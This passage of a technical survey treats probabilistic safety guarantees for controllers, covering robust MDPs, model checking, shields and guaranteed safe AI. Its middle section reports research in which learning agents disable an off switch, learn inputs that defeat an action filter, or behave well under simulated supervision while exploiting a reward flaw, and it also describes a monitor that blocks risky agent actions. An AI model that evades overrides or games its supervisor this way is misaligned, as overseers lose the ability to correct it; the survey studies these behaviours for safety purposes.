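For example, if a tenth of conflicts happen on ice, the 0.0001 probability for braking could be an average of 0.00005 on dry roads and 0.00055 on icy roads. The table already includes this disturbance, so the reachability calculation needs nothing more.

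Keeping x separate is still useful because, as with quiet and busy streets, the average is wrong once the mix changes. In a month when all roads are icy, the million-step risk for a vehicle that always brakes is 0.42 instead of 0.095. Schott and colleagues describe a similar problem with robots trained in simulation, where friction, mass and motor response differ from those of the real machine.

### Random, bounded and adaptive interference

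A guarantee also depends on what the modeller assumes about the source of the interference. Here are three assumptions about the override, for a controller that always swerves:

| Assumption about missed cases | Serious collision per conflict | Within a million steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| random, exactly 10% | 0.00014 | 0.13 |
| unknown rate of at most 20%, worst case | 0.00018 | 0.16 |
| an opponent can switch off the override at will | 0.0005 | 0.39 |

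With random interference, the guarantee applies to the average outcome. It accounts for chance variation but not for an error in the assumed distribution, so 0.13 is an underestimate if the true miss rate is 15%.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every possibility in a stated set and needs no probabilities within that set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, note that engineers often design real systems around unknown but bounded disturbances. The guarantee covers nothing outside the set, so a cautious engineer will want a large one, but if the set is too large, the result is useless. Schott and colleagues warn that a policy trained to cope with every conceivable environment ends up choosing its actions uniformly at random. In the running example, an adversary who could set any probabilities would make braking and swerving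 equally fatal, so there would be no reason to prefer either.

In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and the policy should do well under the worst of them. The shape of this set matters as well as its size. Grand-Clément explains that for general sets, the problem loses much of what makes ordinary MDPs tractable. The usual remedy is to assume rectangularity, which means that an adversary chooses the worst-case probabilities for each state, or each state-action pair, independently of the others. Slightly modified versions of the standard algorithms then work.

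Assuming independence can overstate the risk, though. Suppose the probability of a conflict per step ranges from 0.0002 on quiet streets to 0.005 on busy ones, and braking carries the same risks on dry and icy roads as above. A rectangular adversary can combine busy streets with ice, which gives always braking a million-step risk of 0.94. If the city salts its busy streets and ice occurs only on quiet ones, that combination never arises, and the true worst case is a dry, busy street, with a risk of 0.22. Grand-Clément also covers non-rectangular sets, including one kind called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice", which limits how many deviations the adversary can make.

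An adaptive opponent observes what the controller does and responds, so a guarantee has to hold for every strategy the opponent might use. This turns the MDP into a two-player game. Grand-Clément shows that rectangular robust MDPs correspond to certain games of this type, so the mathematics of bounded and adaptive interference overlaps a good deal. In practice, the two differ in what the opponent can learn. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, analyse only adversaries that apply a fixed rule to the current state, and leave all others to future work.

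In large systems, researchers often cannot compute the worst case, so they train an attacker alongside the controller. Schott and colleagues call this adversarial training and consider it the most widely used defence against attacks on learned controllers. However, a controller that withstands the attacker it trained with may still fail against a better one.

The safety layer can adapt too. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023) trains a safety agent that observes the action a task agent proposes and decides whether to take over. Each intervention carries a fixed penalty, so the safety agent learns to step in only where the violations it prevents outweigh that penalty. In the running example, replacing a swerve with braking prevents 0.0004 serious collisions per conflict. If each collision counts as 1 and later conflicts are ignored, a safety agent with a penalty above 0.0004 would never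 override a swerve. The function I changes as both agents learn, so miss rates measured early in training may not hold later.

### How learning systems respond to overrides

The controller can also adapt to the override. A reinforcement learner adjusts its policy to get more reward, so it may learn to avoid an override that reduces its reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter on its actions.

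*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, credits Orseau and Armstrong (2016) with the general form of this problem, safe interruptibility, which is how to design agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), their formal version lets the probability that an interruption takes effect rise towards 1 during training, so that the learner still gets enough experience of its own choices. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it ends up with a policy that would be optimal without them.

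Langlois and Everitt generalise this in the modified-action MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the controller's policy is π. If the override depends only on the state and the proposed action, P_A follows from the function I above:

P_A(a' | π, s) = Σ_a π(a | s) I(a' | s, a).

P_A can also depend on the whole policy, a dependence that the interference function I cannot represent. For example, a supervisor might first run the policy in a simulation and block it in reality if it misbehaves in the simulation.

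Their main result is that learning algorithms that all find an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP can behave differently once something modifies their actions:

- Q-learning estimates how good each action is in each state. It credits the result to the action that was executed and assumes that the best action will follow. It therefore ignores overrides and learns the policy that would be best without them.
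- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. They take overrides fully into account, including any way to evade them.
- Sarsa resembles Q-learning but uses the next action that actually occurs. It learns to stay away from situations in which overrides will cost it reward, though it ignores an override of its present action. A variant that uses the action the policy would have chosen ignores overrides altogether.

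The variant matters because both versions of Sarsa learn about the policy they are currently following, but only one responds to overrides. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had linked this difference in response to whether an algorithm learns about its current policy.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Q-learning and the Sarsa variant left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. It is desirable for an agent to ignore changes to its actions when they come from a supervisor, but not when they come from damage to itself, and none of the algorithms distinguished between these cases.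 The results come from 15 training runs per algorithm, and individual runs of the Sarsa variant fluctuated between strategies on the off-switch grid.

In a third test, a supervisor checked policies in simulation, and the reward function had a flaw that the agent could exploit. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in simulation but exploited the flaw in reality, and this policy earned the most reward. Q-learning exploited the flaw in both settings, and the supervisor stopped it every time. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's failure arguably preferable, because the supervisor can see from it that the reward function is wrong.

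These differences depend partly on which action the training record lists. If it lists the proposed action instead of the executed one, the override becomes part of the transition function, as in T_I above, and Q-learning adapts to it as it does to the rest of the environment. This requires the override to depend only on the state and the proposed action.

Oh and colleagues deliberately train this way. Their safety filter replaces an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which some policy can avoid failure with certainty. They prove that a learner trained and deployed with such a filter can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. Adapting to the filter is harmless here because the filter replaces every unsafe action, whatever the policy. But the proof requires that there be states in which failure can be avoided with certainty.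 The running example has none, since both braking and swerving can end in a serious collision.

With the leaky override, a learner can benefit from the misses. If a serious collision counts as ten minor ones, the expected severity is 0.0104 for proposing to swerve and 0.0109 for proposing to brake, so the learner proposes to swerve. If an operator later removed the override because serious collisions had become rare, the probability of a serious collision would rise from 0.00014 to 0.0005 per conflict. Q-learning that records the executed actions would also propose swerving, since it ignores the override. The convergence proof for that case depends on the misses, because it requires the learner to experience every action in every state repeatedly, and a perfect override would never let it swerve.

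In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) re-examine the modified-action MDP using causal diagrams. They conclude that how an agent chooses generally depends on how overrides work, even though the agent does not know when choosing whether an override will occur. They also question the kind of diagram that Langlois and Everitt use to identify incentives, because one diagram can be interpreted in ways that lead to different conclusions. This problem affects Langlois and Everitt's classification of incentives more than their main result, since their convergence proofs rest on equations and their experiments do not need the diagrams.

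### Interference with the agent's goal

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues use "interference" for an effect of a hazard instead of a cause. Given a set G of goal states, they distinguish three kinds:

- Reversible: the agent can still reach the goal without losing any reward. An example is a random slip that it can correct.
- Irreversible: the agent can still reach the goal, but with some loss, for instance after a movement that strains a robot's joints.
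- Blocking: the agent can no longer reach the goal, as after a crash that ends the run.

In the running example, if the goal is to finish a trip, a serious collision is blocking. A minor one is irreversible if it reduces the reward at all, and reversible otherwise. This scale does not measure harm to other people. A car that injured a cyclist and drove on could still reach its destination, so the interference might be reversible even though the severity was high.

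The categories come from a systematic mapping of research on safe reinforcement learning. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues searched six digital libraries for papers published between January 2017 and August 2022, found 418 and kept the 72 that tested a new or extended method and took risk into account. They identified 178 hazards in these papers, called them risk factors, and classed 57 as reversible, 74 as irreversible and 47 as blocking.

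These counts reflect what researchers chose to study and are weak evidence of how often such hazards occur in real systems. The labels are partly subjective, as the researchers who assigned them acknowledge, and 67 of the 178 hazards had no real-world severity because they came from abstract problems such as grid worlds. The main target was the agent itself in 148 cases and a person, robot or other agent in only 10. None of the 72 papers optimised for the worst case.

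Rare events are the largest gap. The mapping bases a hazard's frequency rating on the average probability of the harmful transition across the states and actions in which it can occur, and an average below 0.01 counts as very rare. In the running example, the probability of a serious collision is 0.0001 for braking and 0.0005 for swerving, so the average is 0.0003, well below that threshold. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues could not assign a frequency to 35 hazards, and they found no very rare hazards among the other 143.

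## What can be proved about a given model

In a finite model, a very rare event is no harder to analyse than a common one. Software can calculate the probability of a serious collision from the transition function, without having to observe one. The usual technique is probabilistic model checking, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues review along with PRISM, a program that performs it.

### From a requirement to a number

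An engineer first writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a run unfolds. In PRISM's notation, F stands for "eventually" and can carry a time limit. For the vehicle in the running example, a requirement might be

P≤0.1 [ F≤1,000,000 serious collision ],

which means that the probability of a serious collision within a million steps is at most 0.1.

In verification, the software checks whether the requirement holds under every policy, including policies that depend on past states and actions or choose actions at random. In synthesis, it looks for a single policy that meets the requirement. In the running example, verification fails because always swerving gives a risk of 0.39, but synthesis succeeds because always braking gives 0.095. If the engineer has already fixed the controller's policy, there is only one policy to check, so verification and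 synthesis amount to the same check.

Both tasks need the highest and lowest reachability probabilities over all policies. For states outside the unsafe set U, the equations are

Rmax_{k+1}(s) = max over a of Σ_{s'} T(s' | s, a) Rmax_k(s')

Rmin_{k+1}(s) = min over a of Σ_{s'} T(s' | s, a) Rmin_k(s'),

and both values are always 1 in U. The equation for a fixed policy averages over the actions that the policy might choose, whereas these take the worst or the best action. Value iteration computes them in repeated passes, starting from 1 for a serious collision and 0 for every other state. The minimum always comes from braking, so it follows the earlier calculation for that policy, from 10⁻⁷ for cruise after two passes to 0.095 after a million. The maximum comes from swerving and rises from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.39 over the same passes. The software also records which action gave the minimum, and so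 produces the safest policy along with its risk.

When a requirement has no time limit, value iteration has no last pass, so tools commonly stop once the values barely change. This can greatly underestimate the risk when events are rare. The true probability that the vehicle ever has a serious collision is 1, but from the second pass on, no value changes by more than about 10⁻⁷ per pass. A tool that stopped when changes fell below 10⁻⁶ would report a risk of 10⁻⁷. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention variants of value iteration that guarantee the accuracy of the result.

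Some requirements involve more than reaching a state, for example "after every minor collision, the vehicle eventually stops for inspection". For these, the software builds an automaton that tracks a run's progress toward meeting the requirement, and adds the automaton's state to the vehicle's. Computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the requirement. It grows only polynomially with the number of states in the model, but every extra yes-or-no variable doubles that number.

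### A vehicle in a warehouse

*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. The model has a failure state and 16 other states, one for each combination of four yes-or-no conditions: whether the vehicle is passing through a door, whether a fixed obstacle is in its path, whether a human is present and whether another robot is present. The vehicle's policy is fixed, so the model is a Markov chain.

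The method's probabilities come from tests in each situation. When nothing is around, the vehicle has a 0.85 probability per step of staying in that situation, 0.06 of going through a door, 0.05 of meeting another robot, 0.03 of meeting a human and 0.01 of failing. PRISM used these figures to compute the probability of failure within nine steps, which ranges from 0.11 to 0.44 depending on the starting situation.

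A vehicle that starts with nothing around it fails within nine steps with probability 0.20. If it stayed in that situation throughout, with a failure probability of 0.01 per step, the total would be only 0.086. The rest of the risk comes from moving into worse situations, such as having another robot nearby, where the vehicle fails with probability 0.076 per step. The nine-step risk is hard to read off the table, which is a good reason to calculate it.

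Proma and colleagues call their assessment preliminary and represent all failures as a single state. More seriously, they drop any situation that did not come up in testing. In the case study, they assume that four of the 16 situations never came up, and those four are the only ones in which an obstacle blocks the vehicle at a door. The results therefore hold for a warehouse where nothing ever blocks a doorway. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss rare but dangerous situations in this way.

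### Long-run safety as a rate

These calculations require choosing a time limit, because without one the chance of staying safe is usually zero for good and bad systems alike. Jang and colleagues avoid this choice by measuring how fast the chance of staying safe falls over time.

Let z_k(s) be the probability of staying safe for k steps from state s. One more step multiplies the list of these probabilities by a matrix Q, which is the transition table for the chosen policy without the unsafe states. After many steps,

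z_k(s) ≈ c φ(s) γᵏ,

where c is a constant. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the dominant eigenvalue of Q, and φ is the matching eigenvector, which means that Qφ = γφ. For the vehicle that always brakes, setting φ(cruise) = 1 gives three equations:

γ = 0.999 + 0.001 φ(conflict)

γ φ(conflict) = 0.99 + 0.0099 φ(minor collision)

γ φ(minor collision) = 1

The solution is γ ≈ 0.9999999 and φ(conflict) ≈ 0.9999. The chance of having stayed safe therefore falls by about one part in ten million per step, and a vehicle now in a conflict has a 0.01% lower chance of staying safe for a long time than one that is cruising. For the policy of always swerving, γ ≈ 0.9999995. The eigenvalue γ ranks the two policies even though both eventually lead to a serious collision.

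Jang and colleagues illustrate this on a small grid, where a robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.6 and may otherwise slip to a neighbouring cell or stay put. Robots that start near a hazard fail more often at first, but the survival curves from three starting cells eventually become parallel on a logarithmic scale because γ is the same for all of them.

The approximation assumes, among other things, that the system can get from any safe state to any other before it fails. The running example meets this condition, since the vehicle returns to cruising even after a minor collision. Jang and colleagues expect most realistic robots to meet it too, provided their safe states are connected. Brake wear violates the condition, because a worn brake does not recover on its own.

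The EigenSafe method is meant for systems for which nobody has written down Q. It trains a neural network to estimate γ and φ from recorded runs, so the result is an estimate rather than a proof. In the running example, distinguishing braking from swerving would require an error in γ well below 4 × 10⁻⁷. The recordings would also contain only about one serious collision per ten million steps of braking.

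### When an input is wrong

A model checker gives the right answer for whatever table it receives. Suppose that braking in a conflict really leads to a serious collision with some probability other than the 0.0001 in the table:

| Serious collision when braking | Risk in a million steps, always braking | Safer action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.095 | brake |
| 0.0002 | 0.18 | brake |
| 0.0005 | 0.39 | no difference |
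| 0.001 | 0.63 | swerve |

Using the table's probability of 0.0001, the software proves that braking is the safest policy and that its risk is 0.095. If the true probability is 0.001, the risk is 0.63 and braking is the more dangerous action, although the proof contains no mistake. The choice of action is less sensitive to the error than the risk is, and braking remains the correct choice as long as the true probability is below 0.0005, five times the table's figure.

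*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a more realistic model, with some inputs taken from data and others assumed. The car is either at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 m/s, and braking for a hazard or not, which makes eight main states. Time is continuous, so the model uses rates per hour instead of the probabilities per step used in an MDP. Within each braking state, the car may detect the hazard, overlook it or detect it late, and any of these can end in an accident. An accident counts as serious above 15 m/s and minor below it.

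Popov and colleagues estimated the transition rates between the main states from recordings of human drivers. The recordings contain 2,870 cases in which a car driving fast between intersections began to brake for a hazard without first slowing below 15 m/s, but only two in which a car did so at an intersection. A 95% confidence interval for the intersection rate therefore runs from about an eighth of the estimate to nearly three times it.

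The failure rates of the automated car are assumptions, which the researchers varied to see what mattered. Here are their results for 9,100 hours of operation:

- If the car overlooks one hazard in 1,000 but otherwise drives perfectly, the probability of a serious accident is 0.001. At one hazard in 10,000, it is about a tenth of that.
- If the car detects every hazard but its driving policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour while a hazard is present, the probability of a serious accident is 0.012, and that of any accident exceeds 3%.

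They consider the last figure poor. It works out to roughly 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, about a third of the 10⁻⁵ they give as the target for matching an average human driver in Germany. But this comparison makes the car look safer than it is, because the model leaves out accidents that even perfect automation could not avoid.

Popov and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the driving policy matters most. In their last study, ten runs fell into two groups according to the policy's failure rate, and nothing else made a visible difference. This follows from the inputs. The car overlooked at most one hazard in 10,000, and after a late detection its policy failed at a rate of at most 10⁻³ per hour. Together these contribute about 10⁻⁷ per hour, which was no more than about 1% of the policy's ordinary failure rate in any run. The researchers call rates of one overlooked hazard in 1,000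 or 10,000 very optimistic for a perception system. If the car overlooked one in 100, late detections could matter as much as the driving policy does.

### Proofs for a set of transition functions

Instead of trusting one table, an engineer can use a robust MDP and prove a bound for every table in its set. In the simplest kind, an interval MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit, and any table that respects the limits and adds up to 1 in each row is possible. Value iteration still works, with an extra step for the worst case:

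R_{k+1}(s) = min over a of max over T in 𝒯(s, a) of Σ_{s'} T(s') R_k(s'),

where 𝒯(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities after action a in state s. With intervals, the inner maximum is easy to find. The software gives every next state its lower limit and then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state.

In the running example, suppose that the probability of a serious collision lies between 0.00005 and 0.001 for braking and between 0.0004 and 0.0006 for swerving. In the worst case, always braking has a million-step risk of 0.63 and always swerving has a risk of 0.45. The robust policy is therefore to swerve, and its risk is provably at most 0.45 for every table within the limits. If the original table was right, however, swerving has a risk of 0.39, while braking would have had a risk of 0.095.

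Better data can change the decision back to braking. Suppose the vehicle brakes in 10,000 test conflicts and one ends in a serious collision. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to compute confidence limits for a proportion, gives an upper limit of about 0.00047 at 95% confidence. The worst-case risk of always braking is then 0.38, which makes braking the robust choice again.

The proof guarantees 0.38 for every table within the limits, but the limits hold only with 95% confidence, and only if the test conflicts were independent and resembled those on the road. In a model with 100 such limits, about five would be wrong on average. Engineers can also set limits from physics, such as the greatest possible braking force, or from expert judgement. Judgement may be the only option for events nobody has observed, but it has no confidence level.

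### Checking what a software agent does

Limits on the probability of each error do not determine how often errors occur together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) addresses this problem for software agents, which read files, run commands and send messages for a user. Before each action, a monitor computes an upper bound on the probability that the action breaks a security rule, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

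In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and wants to email the merged file to an outside company. A classifier gives A a 0.9 probability of containing sensitive data and B a 0.2 probability. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If all three are independent, sensitive data is left in A after redaction with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the merged file is sensitive with probability

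0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the tool may fail precisely when A is sensitive, which raises the probability of leftover data in A from 0.09 to 0.1. That data may also turn up only when B is clean, so the two probabilities add up to a worst case of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor with a limit of 0.3 would block the email if it used the worst-case figure and allow it if it assumed independence.

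To find the worst case in general, the method translates the agent's commands into logical rules and considers every combination of true and false facts. It then finds the probabilities of these combinations that make a leak most likely within the known limits. This is a linear program, but its size doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller semidefinite program that uses only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. Every distribution allowed by the linear program also satisfies the constraints of the smaller program, so the smaller program's maximum is never below the true worst case. It may be higher, in which case the monitor may block more than necessary.

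They compared this with three alternatives on recorded command sequences from a benchmark called Intercode. With a risk limit of 20%, the results were:

| Method | Share of risky actions blocked | Share of blocked actions that were risky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| semidefinite program | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Praline, an earlier tool for worst-case bounds | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| random sampling that assumes independence | 0.600 | 1.000 |
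| a yes-or-no threshold for each fact | 0.716 | 0.986 |

The new method took an average of 221 milliseconds per case, compared with 1,015 for Praline. On a different set of tasks, about leaks in cryptographic software, it was slower, taking 1,927 milliseconds to Praline's 330.

Any method that never underestimates the worst case must score 1.000 in the first column, because an action counted as risky if its exact worst-case probability was over the limit. The second column is more informative because it shows that the bound was tight enough to cause no needless blocking here. For both agent benchmarks, the researchers generated the probabilities at random and left out cases with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact answer required too much computation.

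Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that in longer runs, the bound can reach 1 when an agent merges many files, even if each is unlikely to be sensitive. If each of 20 files has a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that at least one is sensitive is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. Known correlations tighten the bound, but someone has to supply them. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot make the redaction tool or the classifier fail more often, which the researchers leave to others to check.

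### Two proposals for larger systems

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, doubt that anyone can write down the transition probabilities for a car or a household robot everywhere it might operate. They think a set of models wide enough to cover every unusual case would give a bound too loose to be useful. They also consider it impractical to prove that such a machine never fails. Instead, they propose proving that the failure rate is below a threshold θ, such as 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, which they call provable probabilistic safety.

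They suggest using formal methods to prove safety in as many situations as possible and using statistics for the rest. For the statistical part, they prove that the failure rate is below θ if

failure rate in simulation + sampling error + machine gap + environment gap < θ.

The machine gap is the change in the failure rate caused by differences between the simulated machine and the real one, and the environment gap is the change caused by differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. The inequality is correct and shows what a proof from simulation has to include. In the running example, if the simulated probability of a serious collision under braking is 0.0001 and the true value is 0.001, the gaps must add up to at least 0.0009. But to know that, an engineer would already need a good estimate of the true value. He and colleagues propose to estimate the gaps by comparing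 samples from simulation and reality, and admit that this is hard for irregular distributions with many variables. They call the scheme a roadmap, and most of the remaining work is on the gap terms.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, have a wider aim, which includes AI systems more capable than people. Their argument against relying on tests is that testers can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for instance, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose that a safety guarantee should have three components:

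- A world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. In the running example, this is the transition function, or a set of them.
- A safety specification, which defines what is acceptable, such as a risk of at most 0.1 in a million steps.
- A verifier, which produces a proof or a bound that others can check. A model checker is one example.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list a set of possible human behaviours and that the verifier check them all. This is the same idea as an interval MDP, but with a set of behaviours instead of a range of numbers.

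If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For n = 1,000,000, this bound is 0.905 when ε = 10⁻⁷, but only 0.37 when ε = 10⁻⁶. A guarantee over a million steps is therefore weak unless ε is far below one in a million, and evidence for such a small ε is as hard to get as evidence for a small accident rate.

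### The gap between model and world

The main objection to such proofs is that they cover only the model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that software could hardly obtain accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the internal workings of the onboard software but not the landing. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that somebody still has to show that a world model matches reality, and would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds also criticises a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove their products harmless to humans, because biologists do not yet know what much of the relevant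 material does.

Supporters accept that the guarantees are about a model, but *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the model can be vague as long as it is not wrong. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without anyone knowing the exact temperature. A model made of such claims is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. The post adds that a runtime monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious controller if they diverge. Proofs can also cover a short period and be renewed before it ends. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

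That last point is fair, and it answers those who would reject world models altogether. The argument about overapproximation is weaker, because it is easy to make a model sound by making it vague, and the resulting bound may be useless. For braking, a bound of "at most 0.001" is sound whether the true value is 0.0001 or 0.001, but the best guarantee it supports is a million-step risk of at most 0.63. Proving a smaller upper bound requires evidence about the world that rules out the higher values.

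Critics doubt that this can work outside narrow settings. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would need. Another comment on the post calls useful overapproximations infeasible and says runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, though, because the guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them while the system runs.

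Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives a different reply in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that are verifiable. This is persuasive for cryptographic keys and computer hardware, which he names as targets. Another commenter points out that a programmer can prove that a program meets its specification, but would need a model of somebody else's server to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in it. Likewise, proving that the four-state vehicle will never block the fire engine would require a model of the fire engine.

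In the same discussion, Omohundro cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human with a PhD by 2026. AI systems have since gone beyond that and now produce machine-checked proofs of famous open problems. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described the labour of finding proofs as a very high burden, but this objection is now much weaker. Better theorem proving does not supply the missing measurements, however, so the dispute over world models has changed little.

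In early 2025, a supporter of guaranteed safe AI conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations of it yet and pointed to projects funded by ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked. Existing applications of model checking are narrower and often serve as one piece of evidence among several. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that inspects a nuclear store and slows down or halts as radiation rises. Their software inserts PRISM's results into the robot's written safety argument and updates the argument whenever the requirements or the results change. They have built the part that works before deployment, but the parts that would check the model's assumptions during operation and repeat the proofs after a change to the robot are still a proposal.

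## What can be proved about a safety layer that overrides the controller

The proofs in the previous section apply to policies that an engineer can analyse or choose. Many controllers are neural networks too large to analyse, and some keep changing as they learn. In these cases, an engineer can put a shield between the controller and the machine and try to prove a property of the shield that holds whatever action the controller proposes.

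### The classical shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield in advance from a safety requirement and a model of how the surroundings can behave. The shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from, or check the controller's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe.

The permitted actions come from a backward computation, which Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate with a drone flying among buildings in a southwest wind. The computation ignores how likely a transition is and considers only whether it is possible:

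1. Mark every state in the unsafe set as dangerous.
2. Mark any other state as dangerous if every action there might lead to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.
4. In each unmarked state, permit exactly the actions that cannot lead to a dangerous state.

In the cell next to a building, the wind may push the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east, so the cell is dangerous. Later passes mark cells two and three steps away as dangerous too. The shield therefore intervenes well before a collision. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that has to slow down long before it reaches the edge of a cliff.

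While the system runs, the shield only has to look up whether the proposed action is permitted in the current state. Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, since otherwise step 2 would have marked it, and every permitted action leads to an unmarked state. A run that starts in an unmarked state therefore never enters the unsafe set.

The classical shield is also maximally permissive, meaning that it never alters a policy that is already safe. A blocked action might lead to a dangerous state, from which every policy has some chance of entering the unsafe set. A policy with no chance of entering the unsafe set therefore never takes a blocked action.

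*Towards Responsible AI* describes permissiveness through a shield's interference set. For a given controller, this set contains every pair of a past run τ and a present observation o at which the shield might step in:

J = {(τ, o) : after τ and o, the controller may choose an action that the shield forbids or replaces}.

A shield that always executes its own safe policy prevents every failure but interferes almost everywhere, while one that never overrides the controller has an empty interference set and offers no protection. The thesis proves that, for every controller, the classical shield's interference set is contained in that of any other shield that guarantees safety.

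This result depends on the requirement having the form "never enter the unsafe set". No such best shield exists for a requirement like "stop for an inspection at some point". To guarantee an inspection, a shield must force one at some step, which interferes with a controller that would have stopped one step later. All interventions also count equally in the interference set, so a slight reduction in speed counts as much as an emergency stop.

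The vehicle in the running example cannot have a classical shield, because both braking and swerving can end in a serious collision. It does not matter how likely the collision is, so a probability of 0.0001 rules out a shield just as 0.5 would. The backward computation marks conflict, cruise and minor collision as dangerous, in that order, which leaves no safe state. If braking could never end in a serious collision, all three states would be safe, and the shield would permit braking and block swerving.

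One remedy is to permit only the actions with the lowest achievable risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) extend the classical shield in this way in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. For the vehicle, this means always braking, with a risk of 0.095 over a million steps. If the requirement allows a risk of 0.1, a controller could swerve in its first 13 conflicts, brake in all the others, and still meet the requirement with a risk of 0.0998. The extended shield would block all 13 swerves anyway.

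### Risk limits for single actions

A more common remedy is to set a threshold for each action. Let p(s, a) be the highest probability of staying safe that any later policy can achieve after action a in state s, and let p(s) be its value for the best action in s. There are two versions:

- With an absolute threshold λ, the shield permits a if p(s, a) ≥ λ.
- With a relative threshold λ, it permits a if p(s, a) ≥ λ p(s).

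*Towards Responsible AI* compares absolute and relative thresholds for λ = 0.6 in a state where the best action stays safe with probability 0.75. The absolute threshold permits actions that stay safe with probability at least 0.6, and the relative one permits those with probability at least 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The absolute threshold is stricter, but it permits no action in a state where the best one falls below 0.6. A relative threshold always permits at least the best action, which is one reason Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) prefer it in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield computes the probabilities during operation and looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so Könighofer and colleagues warn that the system may end up in a state where every action is risky.

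Each check is calculated as if the controller will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but it may not. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a system that passes through four states in a row. In each state, action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1. The check permits B in the first state because choosing A in the other three would keep the total at 0.1. The same reasoning permits B in each later state, so a controller that always takes B fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

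Another example in *Towards Responsible AI* shows that the total risk can even reach 1 with a relative threshold. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the controller can either leave a state for good, with a 0.01 probability of failure, or wait. Waiting fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the system to the same state. The best achievable probability of staying safe is 0.99. Waiting once and then leaving gives 0.9 × 0.99, which is exactly λ times the best, so the shield permits waiting. It permits waiting again each time the system returns to the state, and a controller that always waits is certain to fail eventually.

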